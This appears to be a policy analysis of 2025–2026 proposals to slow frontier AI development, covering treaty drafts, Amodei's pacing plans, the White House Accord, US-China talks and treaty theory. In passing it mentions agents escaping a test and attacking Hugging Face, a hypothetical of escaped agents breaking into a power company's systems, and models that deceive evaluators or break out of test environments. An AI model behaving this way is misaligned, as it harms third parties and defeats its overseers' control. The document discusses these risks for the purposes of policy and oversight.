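Enforcement could be the most serious drawback. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, a country could sabotage another's AI project with a cyberattack or destroy its chips in a military strike. Under the draft, members would agree not to treat a justified strike as an act of aggression. A nuclear power seems unlikely to accept this for a strike on its own territory. The threat would be more credible against weaker countries, which may be one reason the draft relies on the United States and China to lead.

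The drafters acknowledge that there is no political will for the treaty today. They suggest that the two governments begin by sharing information and notifying each other of large training runs, then test ways of checking limits before adopting any. This could take several years, and they argue that delay makes the treaty harder to enforce.

### A treaty that depends on audits

Other authors would allow large training runs under supervision. In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals for international agreements and put forward a "conditional" treaty. Developers could train a model above a compute threshold only if it passed audits, and governments would have to pause its development if their AI safety institutes found an unacceptable risk. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models.

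They leave the threshold to the institutes. In the proposals they reviewed, the suggested starting points for regulation range from 10^21 FLOP, by Miotti and Wasil, to 10^25 FLOP, by the campaign group PauseAI, a 10,000-fold difference. This disagreement matters less in a conditional treaty, because a company that crosses the threshold can still finish its model.

Public auditors would test a model at intervals during training, often with access to its inner workings. Other auditors would check whether the developer had good safety procedures and could protect the model from theft. A small company with a harmless model would lose time and money but could continue, so the treaty would give up fewer benefits than MIRI's would.

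The drawback is that it relies on the tests that MIRI distrusts. Suppose auditors test a run of 10^26 FLOP at ten equal intervals. Total compute rises by only about 11% between the last two tests, so they would have plenty of warning if capabilities grew smoothly. But the training between those tests uses 10^25 FLOP, ten times MIRI's ceiling, and a new ability could suddenly appear during it. The tests could also miss an ability that was present all along.

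Much depends on what happens when the audit is inconclusive. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But they also write that states should pause development if the institutes determine that it does, which puts the burden on the institutes.

The review quotes the UK AI Security Institute's view that tests can't currently certify a system as safe. If the institutes took the first rule literally, they might have to stop most models above the threshold, which would make the conditional treaty almost as restrictive as MIRI's. The second rule would make the treaty much easier for companies to accept, but the treaty would then protect people only from dangers that auditors could already demonstrate.

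### How the limits would end

Countries may be more willing to sign a broad treaty if they know how they can get out of it. In July 2026, Finke examined how a compute ceiling like MIRI's might be lifted. He distinguishes relaxing an agreement, by raising the ceiling in steps, from ending it altogether. The arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed mainly cover withdrawal by a single country, and none of them specify conditions for ending the whole treaty.

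He judges possible conditions by how accurately they reflect the remaining danger, how well they preserve each country's freedom to decide, how clear it is to everyone that they have been met, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully. He ranks accuracy first and precedent last, but the criteria conflict. A fixed expiry date, for instance, is completely clear but would arrive whether or not AI had become safer. Companies that expected the treaty to lapse could also spend its last months preparing to race.

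A panel of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might disagree with it about which risks matter or how much caution they require. As a compromise, Finke recommends that the treaty last for a fixed period and that an organization set up at the start work out the conditions for relaxing the limits afterward. Countries could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. These terms would let countries sign before they agree on what would count as safe, though they would postpone the hardest disagreement.

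Finke suggests requiring four months' notice to withdraw, because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long. If a country outside the treaty began building one, members could leave in time to stay ahead. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other countries could still attack its facilities.

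MIRI's terms are stricter because a country that kept its chips could act quickly. At the speeds used above, 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days. Four months' notice would give other members time to negotiate or resume their own training, but not much time to prevent a race. But few governments would sign a treaty they could leave only by giving up their AI industry. Finke warns that a country with too little freedom to withdraw becomes more likely to break the rules instead.

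Scher and colleagues would consider lifting their restrictions once safety researchers had a multi-year record of solving problems in making AI do what people intend, and broadly agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Society would also need to be protected against misuse, and development would need to continue in a closely monitored international project.

The ceiling could make these conditions hard to meet. The drafters expect the toughest safety problems to appear only in more capable systems, which their treaty would forbid anyone to train. Researchers could study existing models and improve the underlying theory, and the technical body could exempt some larger safety experiments. Without those experiments, researchers might never gather the evidence needed to end the ban, but each one would carry some of the risk that the ban was meant to prevent.

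## The 2026 proposals to slow only the leading developers

The MIRI draft would bind university laboratories and start-ups as well as the richest companies, but in 2026 several people inside the AI industry proposed limits that would bind few developers besides the richest companies. Between June and November, their demands grew from tests before release to a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, but the developers they wanted to cover hardly changed.

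### Tests for four risks

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei compares frontier models to airplanes, which regulators can ground if they fail safety tests. He would require a qualified third party to test every model above an unspecified compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model's release only because of one of these risks, and the law would need protections against political favoritism.

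Amodei had earlier supported only transparency laws, arguing that nobody knew what form the dangers would take. He recalls that when Anthropic gave itself fixed lists of safety requirements, trivial ones could take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list. Congress can't correct such mistakes in a law as easily as a company can in its own policy. The same objection applies to his list of four, and he answers that the dangers are now clear enough to name.

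He also worries about mass unemployment, but would deal with it through wage insurance, incentives to keep workers, and possibly a basic income. This is a reasonable answer to critics who say a short list of dangerous capabilities leaves out too much. A safety law can leave out some harms if other laws cover them, but those laws would also have to pass.

### A letter about automated research

In July, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter focused on a single activity. According to Fortune (2026), they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace "the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown because they thought the world did not yet have these tools.

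The policy writer Dean Ball, who signed the letter, says that most signers he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*). Such a slowdown makes sense only if the signers expect automated research to accelerate progress far beyond the present pace. They would then be limiting that future acceleration, and companies could continue much as they do now until it arrived.

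### Three steps with different members

Amodei went further in September, after the Hugging Face incident and signs that AI was speeding up its own development. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and Amodei believes an extra year or two of safety research before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

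His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The law firm Holland & Knight says that in the second step, companies might limit the compute they use, the kinds of training they do, and their use of AI to improve AI. They could also agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that could exploit software flaws on its own at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety checks before its developer continued.

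*Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express explains that the global step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. A reluctant government could therefore start with a narrow commitment while companies in democracies accepted wider ones. Gilligan's bargaining model supports this kind of arrangement.

The third level would limit the speed of self-improvement. Amodei compares it to SALT, the Cold War agreements that capped American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. Inspectors inside the data center could tell that training was under way, but not how much of the underlying research AI had done.

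### A waiting period for new models

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five parts, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarizes:

1. Companies assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
2. Independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
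3. Outside evaluators work inside each company.
4. Companies wait, possibly 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
5. Companies meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

The June proposal focused on releases. This one would also cover internal work, including the kind of testing that led to the Hugging Face attack.

The waiting period is meant to prevent *full* recursive self-improvement, with no human involved. The rule limits the use of a new model in research on future ones, which happens earlier and is easier to observe. A company could still train the model and, if it passed the required tests, sell it. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a partisan account of the essay, reports that Anthropic's own 14-day version applies to each model that advances the frontier and exempts safety research. It also reports that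 a qualified agency could extend the legal waiting period.

To illustrate the effect of such a wait, suppose the research for a company's next model would take 120 days with its current model, and a newly trained model can do the research faster. The company uses the current model until the wait is over, then switches to the new one. The table shows how many days the research takes.

| Speed with the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
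|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 100 | 102 | 110 | 115 |
| 2 times as fast | 60 | 67 | 90 | 105 |
| 10 times as fast | 12 | 25 | 66 | 93 |

Even a 90-day wait makes little difference if AI speeds up research only slightly, but with a tenfold speedup it stretches 12 days of research to 93. The rule therefore restrains companies little now and most if AI starts to accelerate research dramatically, which is presumably why Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

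However, 93 days is still less than the original 120. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, told TechCrunch that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from accelerating dramatically from today's pace. The example supports his claim, because a 90-day wait sets a minimum time between generations that is shorter than the present interval if companies currently need four months.

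Which developers would have to wait depends on what "advances the frontier" means. If it means surpassing the best model in the industry, a company in second place could use its new model immediately and would catch up faster. If it means surpassing a company's own previous best, every frontier developer would have to wait, including those behind. The second reading seems better for an agreement among rivals, because no company would lose ground for being in front.

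### A ceiling on capability

Amodei's fifth principle resembles a proposal that OpenAI's Pachocki had made eight days earlier. Developers would agree not to cross a ceiling based on perplexity and other measurements until they could better understand and monitor AI behavior. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

OpenAI reports the logarithm of its models' perplexity on text from its own codebase. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems, and OpenAI expects further "transformative" capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. Developers could set the ceiling just above 0.70. The leaders would have to stop first, and others could continue until they reached the same level. Unlike a waiting period, a ceiling gradually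 removes the leaders' advantage.

thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, although they came almost three years apart. Most of the progress in those years came from later stages of training and step-by-step reasoning, so a limit on perplexity alone would barely have constrained it.

### What the White House Accord requires

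The leading American developers have made one joint commitment, though it doesn't slow them down. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside checks.

When Trump administration officials met the six companies on December 3, they set dates for parts of it. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies committed to having minimum standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same day to review compliance, according to the White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

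The signatories include Google and Meta, which had not signed the Paris call. That is good participation for an agreement on leading developers, but the companies gave up little to join, because none of the agreement's deadlines requires them to train less, wait longer or withhold a model, and each company hires its own auditor.

### Whether followers would catch up

A rule for the leading American companies would be enough only if no developer outside the rule could soon do what it forbids. Chinese developers are the closest behind. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimates that they trail by six or seven months, and would trail by 13 or 14 months if they couldn't follow American work.

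The smaller figure comes mainly from Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models have reached the American level about seven months later on average. To estimate how much further behind they would be without American work, ChinaTalk uses an analysis by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. According to IFP, the top American developers have access to about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Judging by how capability has grown with compute in the past, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation lets Chinese developers make up about half of that lead, or 6.5 months. ChinaTalk's larger figure adds those months to the lag Epoch measured.

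Distillation is only one of the benefits of being behind. A follower can also buy training data months later at a fraction of the price, adopt methods the leaders have already shown to work, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. If the leaders slow down, followers gain less from drafting.

IFP's numbers also give a rough estimate of how much of their lead American companies would lose under a limit on compute. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. If American companies gave up half their compute, they would lose about three months of their lead. If they gave up three quarters, they would lose about six and a half months unless Chinese developers also slowed down. That is nearly all of the lead Epoch measured. ChinaTalk expects limits of this kind to use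 up part of the lead but probably not all of it.

Whether the slowdown would last long enough depends on how much followers rely on the leader. Suppose a follower is seven months behind and has been advancing at the same speed as the leader, with half of its progress coming from the leader's work. If the leader slows to half speed, the follower slows to three quarters. The follower closes the gap by a quarter of a month each month and catches up after 28 months, by which time the leader has delayed its progress by 14 months. A fully independent follower would catch up after 14 months, by which time the leader would have delayed its progress by only seven months.

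On these invented proportions, partial dependence makes the difference between getting the extra year that Amodei wants and falling well short of it.

Longer delays before release might hardly change the gap between American and Chinese developers. If American companies held every new model for another six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six more months to learn from it. Elon Musk, who leads SpaceX, seems to prefer this approach. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he expects research to continue but thinks companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. But if research continues at full speed, release delays do nothing about dangerous models inside companies.

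### When slower leaders don't slow followers

Estimates of China's lag could be too low or too high. Epoch uses public release dates, and American companies often keep their best models internal for months, so ChinaTalk's author would add about two months to the estimated lead. On the other hand, Freedom Bunker reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published on November 4, came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's Astra on one index. Astra had been out for only two months. A single index is much weaker evidence than Epoch's average, but it shows that the lag can vary a lot with the skills a test measures.

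Followers may also come to depend less on the leaders' models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new protections have cut the data harvested for distillation by 90% to 99%. If this lasts, Chinese developers should fall further behind, but they would also slow less if American developers slowed down. The American lead would then be longer at the start of a slowdown but would shrink faster.

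The protections are weakest for programming. Anthropic can hide a model's reasoning, but customers still see the code it writes and many of its actions, such as editing files and running tests. A competitor can collect these, check that the code works and train its own model on them. ChinaTalk thinks programming is where Chinese developers have gained most from following the leaders and where they are closest to the American frontier. This is a concern because a Chinese company with a good enough programming model could begin automating its own research. It would then need the leaders much less, and it would not be subject to a waiting period.

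Theft could remove the delay, since a stolen model gives the thief the leader's capability before release. Any plan to slow only the leaders therefore needs to include security.

The New Indian Express describes a model, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a two-player race in which a leader may pause while the laggard sprints to overtake it. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when its fear of a catastrophe grows, but not when its chip supply falls. Chip controls, which Amodei relies on heavily, may still gain time by slowing the sprint, but they don't give the laggard a reason to stop.

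ChinaTalk concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China to regulate its own companies. The evidence supports this for a slowdown of limited length, but it is much less reassuring about a limit that lasts many years, or about small developers elsewhere who can download a strong Chinese model and improve it.

### Critics who want a wider limit

The campaign group ControlAI argues that AI development itself must be restricted worldwide. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellect and pause advanced development until federal rules are in place. The bill would cover much more activity than Amodei's proposal, but both would be American laws.

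Amodei replies that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. As thezvi notes, that reason seems to apply to a US pause that China doesn't join. He would like to know whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Amodei's other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely, would apply even to that pause.

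Much of this dispute is about how much time safety researchers need. If they need one or two more years, slowing the leaders might be enough. If they need decades, as the MIRI drafters think they might, the followers would catch up long before the work was done.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to the testing that Amodei's plan depends on. They argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, so case-by-case approval could let companies keep taking the same risks with official permission. This criticism applies less to a fixed waiting period, which doesn't depend on test results. But Amodei would still let companies advance after meeting safety thresholds, and someone would have to judge whether they had met them.

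### Who should set the pace

The political scientist Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but doesn't want AI companies designing their own rules. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) focuses on the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf responds that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He expects them to apply for jobs at the company they are checking if they earn a fifth as much as the engineers they work beside. If the company's funders pay them well, they depend on those funders.

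There is some basis for this worry. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that METR gets part of its funding from an organization whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic will also pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Still, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had accelerated more than the company itself estimated, which one would not expect from a captured evaluator. Anthropic can also redact the public version, which is a clearer weakness.

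Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not a complete solution. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which studies AI law, agrees with many of these proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have supported would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only to prevent imminent catastrophic harm. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had opposed overriding state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own proposal.

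Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objects from the opposite side. He told AI companies to police themselves without a "cartel" or anyone's permission, according to Freedom Bunker. Meta signed the Accord, which is consistent with his view because the Accord leaves each signatory responsible for its own controls. But his view suggests that Meta would stay out of a voluntary agreement to slow down together. If a company with Meta's resources stays out, the others have less reason to wait. Amodei therefore calls regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method, since it also covers unwilling companies.

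People who use the word "cartel" also fear that the leaders will use safety rules to keep out new competitors. Amodei told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries to favor rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage, often by exempting companies below a certain revenue or level of training spending. Such exemptions largely address the concern that paperwork will crush start-ups, but they don't help a start-up that wants to reach the frontier. A rule that slowed all the leaders equally would also protect each of them from competition with the others.

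### What competition law allows

American antitrust law treats the Accord and a joint slowdown differently. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to limit output is a classic example. Courts could see an agreement to develop AI more slowly as a limit on output.

Whether the agreement is legal depends largely on how a court classifies it. If its sole purpose is to restrict production, it is illegal *per se*, so the court won't weigh its benefits, and Holland & Knight doubts that any safety argument would save it. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, the court applies the "rule of reason" and weighs the restriction's benefits to competition against its harm. Companies that fund safety research together but set their own development schedules are therefore in a much better legal position than companies that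 agree to slow down. A federal law on joint research only partly protects such projects.

Each company needs to know that the others will hold back. An explicit agreement is the most direct way to know, but it is also the kind of evidence a prosecutor would look for. Embedded evaluators avoid this problem because a company can admit them without consulting its rivals, which helps explain why Anthropic could begin with that step alone.

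Amodei suggests that the government mediate between companies or waive antitrust rules for them. A law imposing the same waiting period on every frontier developer would be simpler, because companies would not need to agree with each other. The AI Futures Project claims that the government could already, with little preparation, require American companies to slow down. A reader replied on its blog that no existing law gives the government that power and that Congress would take too long to pass one. In the meantime, each company can announce its own limits, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait, but it can't make a deal with its rivals to do the same without risking an antitrust violation.

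## The United States, China and the rest of the world

Governments can make the deals that antitrust law makes risky for companies. The United States and China matter most because nearly all the leading developers are based in one or the other. If only these two had to agree, they could in principle accept strict limits. An agreement open to every country would have to suit many more governments, so it would probably require less of each. The talks so far have required very little, even though they involved only two countries.

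### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. This agreement is about as narrow as a rule can be, since it covers one kind of decision and no developer had to change a model to comply.

The next step came 18 months later, when Xi and President Donald Trump agreed at a May 2026 summit in Beijing to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first session in September. China's commerce ministry describes the session as part of the two countries' regular trade talks (Wallstreetcn, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*).

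Xi visited Washington later that month, and the governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while China's state news agency, Xinhua, uses the usual term, AI (*Urgent*, 2026). The White House fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The governments also had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

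An incident channel is easy to accept because it doesn't limit what anyone builds, but it could prevent a disaster. If agents escaped from an American company's test and broke into a Chinese power company's computers, Chinese officials might take this for a deliberate attack, and a prompt warning could stop them from retaliating. But the US government can only report what it knows, and OpenAI did not learn of the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it happened. A useful channel would therefore also need rules that make developers monitor their models and report quickly to their own governments.

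Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC that both wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but said "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The next day he promised "joint guardrails" but still did not say what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

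Bessent was more specific, saying the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That goes well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. China's foreign ministry mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The Czech report also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

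An officer who approves 500 targets in an hour has about seven seconds for each, so although a human is involved, the machine has in effect made the decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. Neither the United States nor China has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

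None of these understandings restricts the training or release of a model, though the dialogue may move closer to doing so. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, argues that the two sides should next discuss what developers should be required to do before release. The governments scheduled the second session for November 27, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

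### Shared fears and different rules

On September 14, two days after Amodei called for a slower pace, the Chinese standards committee TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework names some of the dangers that worry American developers most, including models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. It also recommends that developers check safety during training, not just before release.

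But the framework is only guidance, the technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. China's binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Officials can inspect such a company's training data and algorithms, but no outside evaluator has a right to stay inside the company while it develops a model. Zhao added that releasing a model for anyone to download may not clearly count as offering a service. By the same logic, the rules may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research, and self-improvement would happen during that research.

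The two countries could thus agree on a list of dangers and still cover different activities. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank based in India, has proposed a common line. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) summarizes the plan, which would cover models that took at least roughly 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP to train *and* have shown capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. It would deal with only four extreme risks:

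- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or nuclear command systems
- help with biological or chemical weapons
- manipulation of people on a large scale
- highly autonomous systems that their operators can't control

The compute figure already has some political support. According to GCSP, South Korea's AI law, TC260's framework and the draft Great American AI Act all use a reference point near 10^26.

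A band is harder to apply than a single number because it leaves unclear whether a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP is covered. If efficiency triples every year, the gap between the bottom and the top of the band equals about two years of progress, so it matters where in the band the threshold is set. The capability condition has a different problem because it compares each model with the state of the art. Suppose an American company builds a model that can plan cyberattacks far better than any earlier one, and a Chinese company matches it six months later. The second model is just as dangerous but no longer well beyond the state of the art, so the rule would cover only the first unless drafters fixed the comparison to a particular date.

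GCSP overstates the agreement when it calls these "the four risks nobody disputes", since the same article describes loss of control as the most debated of the four. The American state laws leave mass manipulation out of their definition of catastrophic risk, and two governments with opposing political systems may find it hard to agree on what counts as manipulation. The list does not include automated AI research as a separate danger, although both Amodei and TC260 name some form of it.

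### Why Beijing objects to "pacing"

On the day TC260 released its framework, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about the American calls to slow down and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten U.S. security. A spokesman replied that spreading threat narratives and engaging in "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The Brussels Times treats the reply as a rejection of pacing. Zhao reads it more narrowly, as a response to Amodei's framing, and thinks it took no position on any particular mechanism. In Washington, Xi did not agree to a slowdown, and Trump did not want one.

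Carlsmith's example of a race helps explain why two governments might fear the same catastrophe and still not slow down. In it, the risk of extinction is 50% if one side rushes and comes first, 60% if its rival comes first, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose a government values a future under its own leadership at 1, a shared order at 0.7, an order its rival leads at 0.4, and extinction at 0. The table multiplies each value by the chance of survival.

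| | The rival rushes | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| The country rushes and gets there first | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 |
| The country holds back | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 |

A government does better by rushing if its rival rushes (0.50 against 0.16) and by holding back if its rival holds back (0.63 against 0.50). It should therefore hold back only if it is at least 72% confident that its rival will too. The table slightly overstates the value of rushing, because two countries that both rush can't both come first. If each has an even chance of coming first, rushing against a rival that also rushes is worth only 0.33, and the confidence needed to hold back falls to 57%.

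Inspections and embedded evaluators are valuable mainly because they can make each government more confident that the other is complying. Carlsmith warns that predictions of cheating can be self-fulfilling. If each government announces that the other will obviously race, both have good reason to race.

The result also depends on how large each government thinks the danger is. If a government puts every risk 30% lower than Carlsmith does, rushing and winning carries a 35% chance of extinction and mutual restraint 7%. Rushing is then almost exactly as good as waiting, even if the rival is certain to wait. A government that thinks the danger is any smaller will rush. Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good" (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). A leader who believes that has little reason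 to give up a lead, whatever China promises.

China's objection is about how much the shared future is worth. Amodei's plan combines a slower pace with stricter controls on chip sales to China, limits on distillation and better protection against theft, all meant to preserve the American lead. If China expected such a deal to keep it in second place, it might value the result at 0.5 instead of 0.7. Restraint would then be worth 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, less than the 0.50 from rushing. China would refuse even if it accepted all of Carlsmith's probabilities and trusted Washington completely.

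Chinese leaders may also expect their position to improve. The Brussels Times argues that China is narrowing the gap in models and adding electricity supply much faster than the United States, so a limit now would constrain China just as its advantages began to matter. The trade scholar Cui Fan says in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

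A deal therefore has to offer a shared future that both countries find attractive enough to accept. A waiting period that kept the present gap might satisfy the United States but not China. A capability ceiling would let China catch up until both countries had reached it, so China might accept it while the United States might not. Negotiators might do better to separate the limits on AI from the dispute over chips. Washington did the opposite in November, when the U.S. Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The new restrictions include chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

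### A deep agreement or a broad one

In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom define an agreement's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is very shallow, even if both countries follow it perfectly. The three political scientists argue that states comply with most treaties largely because those treaties require little change in their behavior. States have more to gain from cheating on a deeper agreement, so it needs stronger enforcement.

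"Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism," a 1998 paper, suggests that a group can achieve deep cooperation, and eventually broad membership, by starting with the states that want the most cooperation and admitting others later. In the paper's model, this can produce a deeper agreement than letting reluctant states help write the rules from the start. This approach is difficult to apply to AI because the keenest governments don't have the leading developers, so they could write strict rules for models that are built elsewhere. The president of the European Commission endorsed pacing in September, but the American and Chinese presidents did not.

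Economist Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) explains why deep agreements have trouble attracting members. In a simplified version with invented numbers, ten identical countries can each adopt a safety measure that costs the adopter 5 and is worth 2 to every country, including the adopter. If all ten adopt it, each gains 20 − 5 = 15. If only two do, each gets 4 − 5 = −1, so they abandon the measure. With three, each gets 6 − 5 = 1, which makes adopting it just worthwhile.

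No fourth country will join. It already gets 6 from the three members without contributing anything, and joining would give it 8 − 5 = 3. None of the three will leave, because the remaining two would then abandon the agreement and every country would get nothing. The agreement therefore stays at three members and produces a total gain of 45 for the ten countries, out of a possible 150.

Barrett found that agreements of this kind tend to attract many members only when full cooperation would add little. In *Consensus Treaties* (2002), he showed that countries can sometimes get everyone to join by requiring less of each, and that such a broad, shallow agreement may do better than a deep one with few members.

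For AI, the balance depends heavily on where the danger is. Suppose two countries account for 90% of the risk and the rest of the world for 10%. If those two cut their risk by 80%, total risk falls by 72%. If every country instead cuts its risk by 20%, the total falls by only 20%. The narrow agreement reduces risk far more, as long as the two countries are willing to make it.

A deal between two countries becomes less effective if activity moves elsewhere. If the outsiders' risk doubles from 10 to 20 points, the total reduction falls from 72% to 62%. The outsiders' risk would have to grow more than sixfold before the two-country deal did worse than a broad agreement's 20% reduction. That assumes the deal causes the growth. If the outsiders' risk would have grown anyway, the growth would also raise the risk remaining under a broad agreement, and the two-country deal would remain better until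 the outsiders' risk had grown 27-fold.

These figures support starting with the United States and China but bringing in others before long, because capabilities get cheaper to develop. If the outsiders' risk doubled every year, total risk would be almost back to its original level after three years, even if the two large powers kept their promises.

Countries can also accept different obligations, as in Gilligan's bargaining model. If the United States and China cut their risk by 80% and all other countries cut theirs by 20%, total risk falls by 74%, barely more than if only the United States and China made cuts. The other countries' contribution matters more later. If their underlying risk doubled, the combined agreement would still leave total risk 66% below its original level. Their participation would matter even more if it kept them from becoming a refuge for developers trying to avoid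 the rules.

### How the Montreal Protocol grew

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is the best-known treaty that started narrow and became broad. Its first version covered five CFCs, which were common in refrigerators and spray cans, and three halons, which were used in fire extinguishers. It required industrial countries to halve their use of the CFCs by the end of the 1990s and freeze their use of the halons. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community initially signed it.

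The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controlled. This ensured that the important countries would be among the first members. An AI treaty could have a similar condition, such as ratification by countries that hold 90% of advanced AI chips. No country would then have to limit itself while its main rival stayed out.

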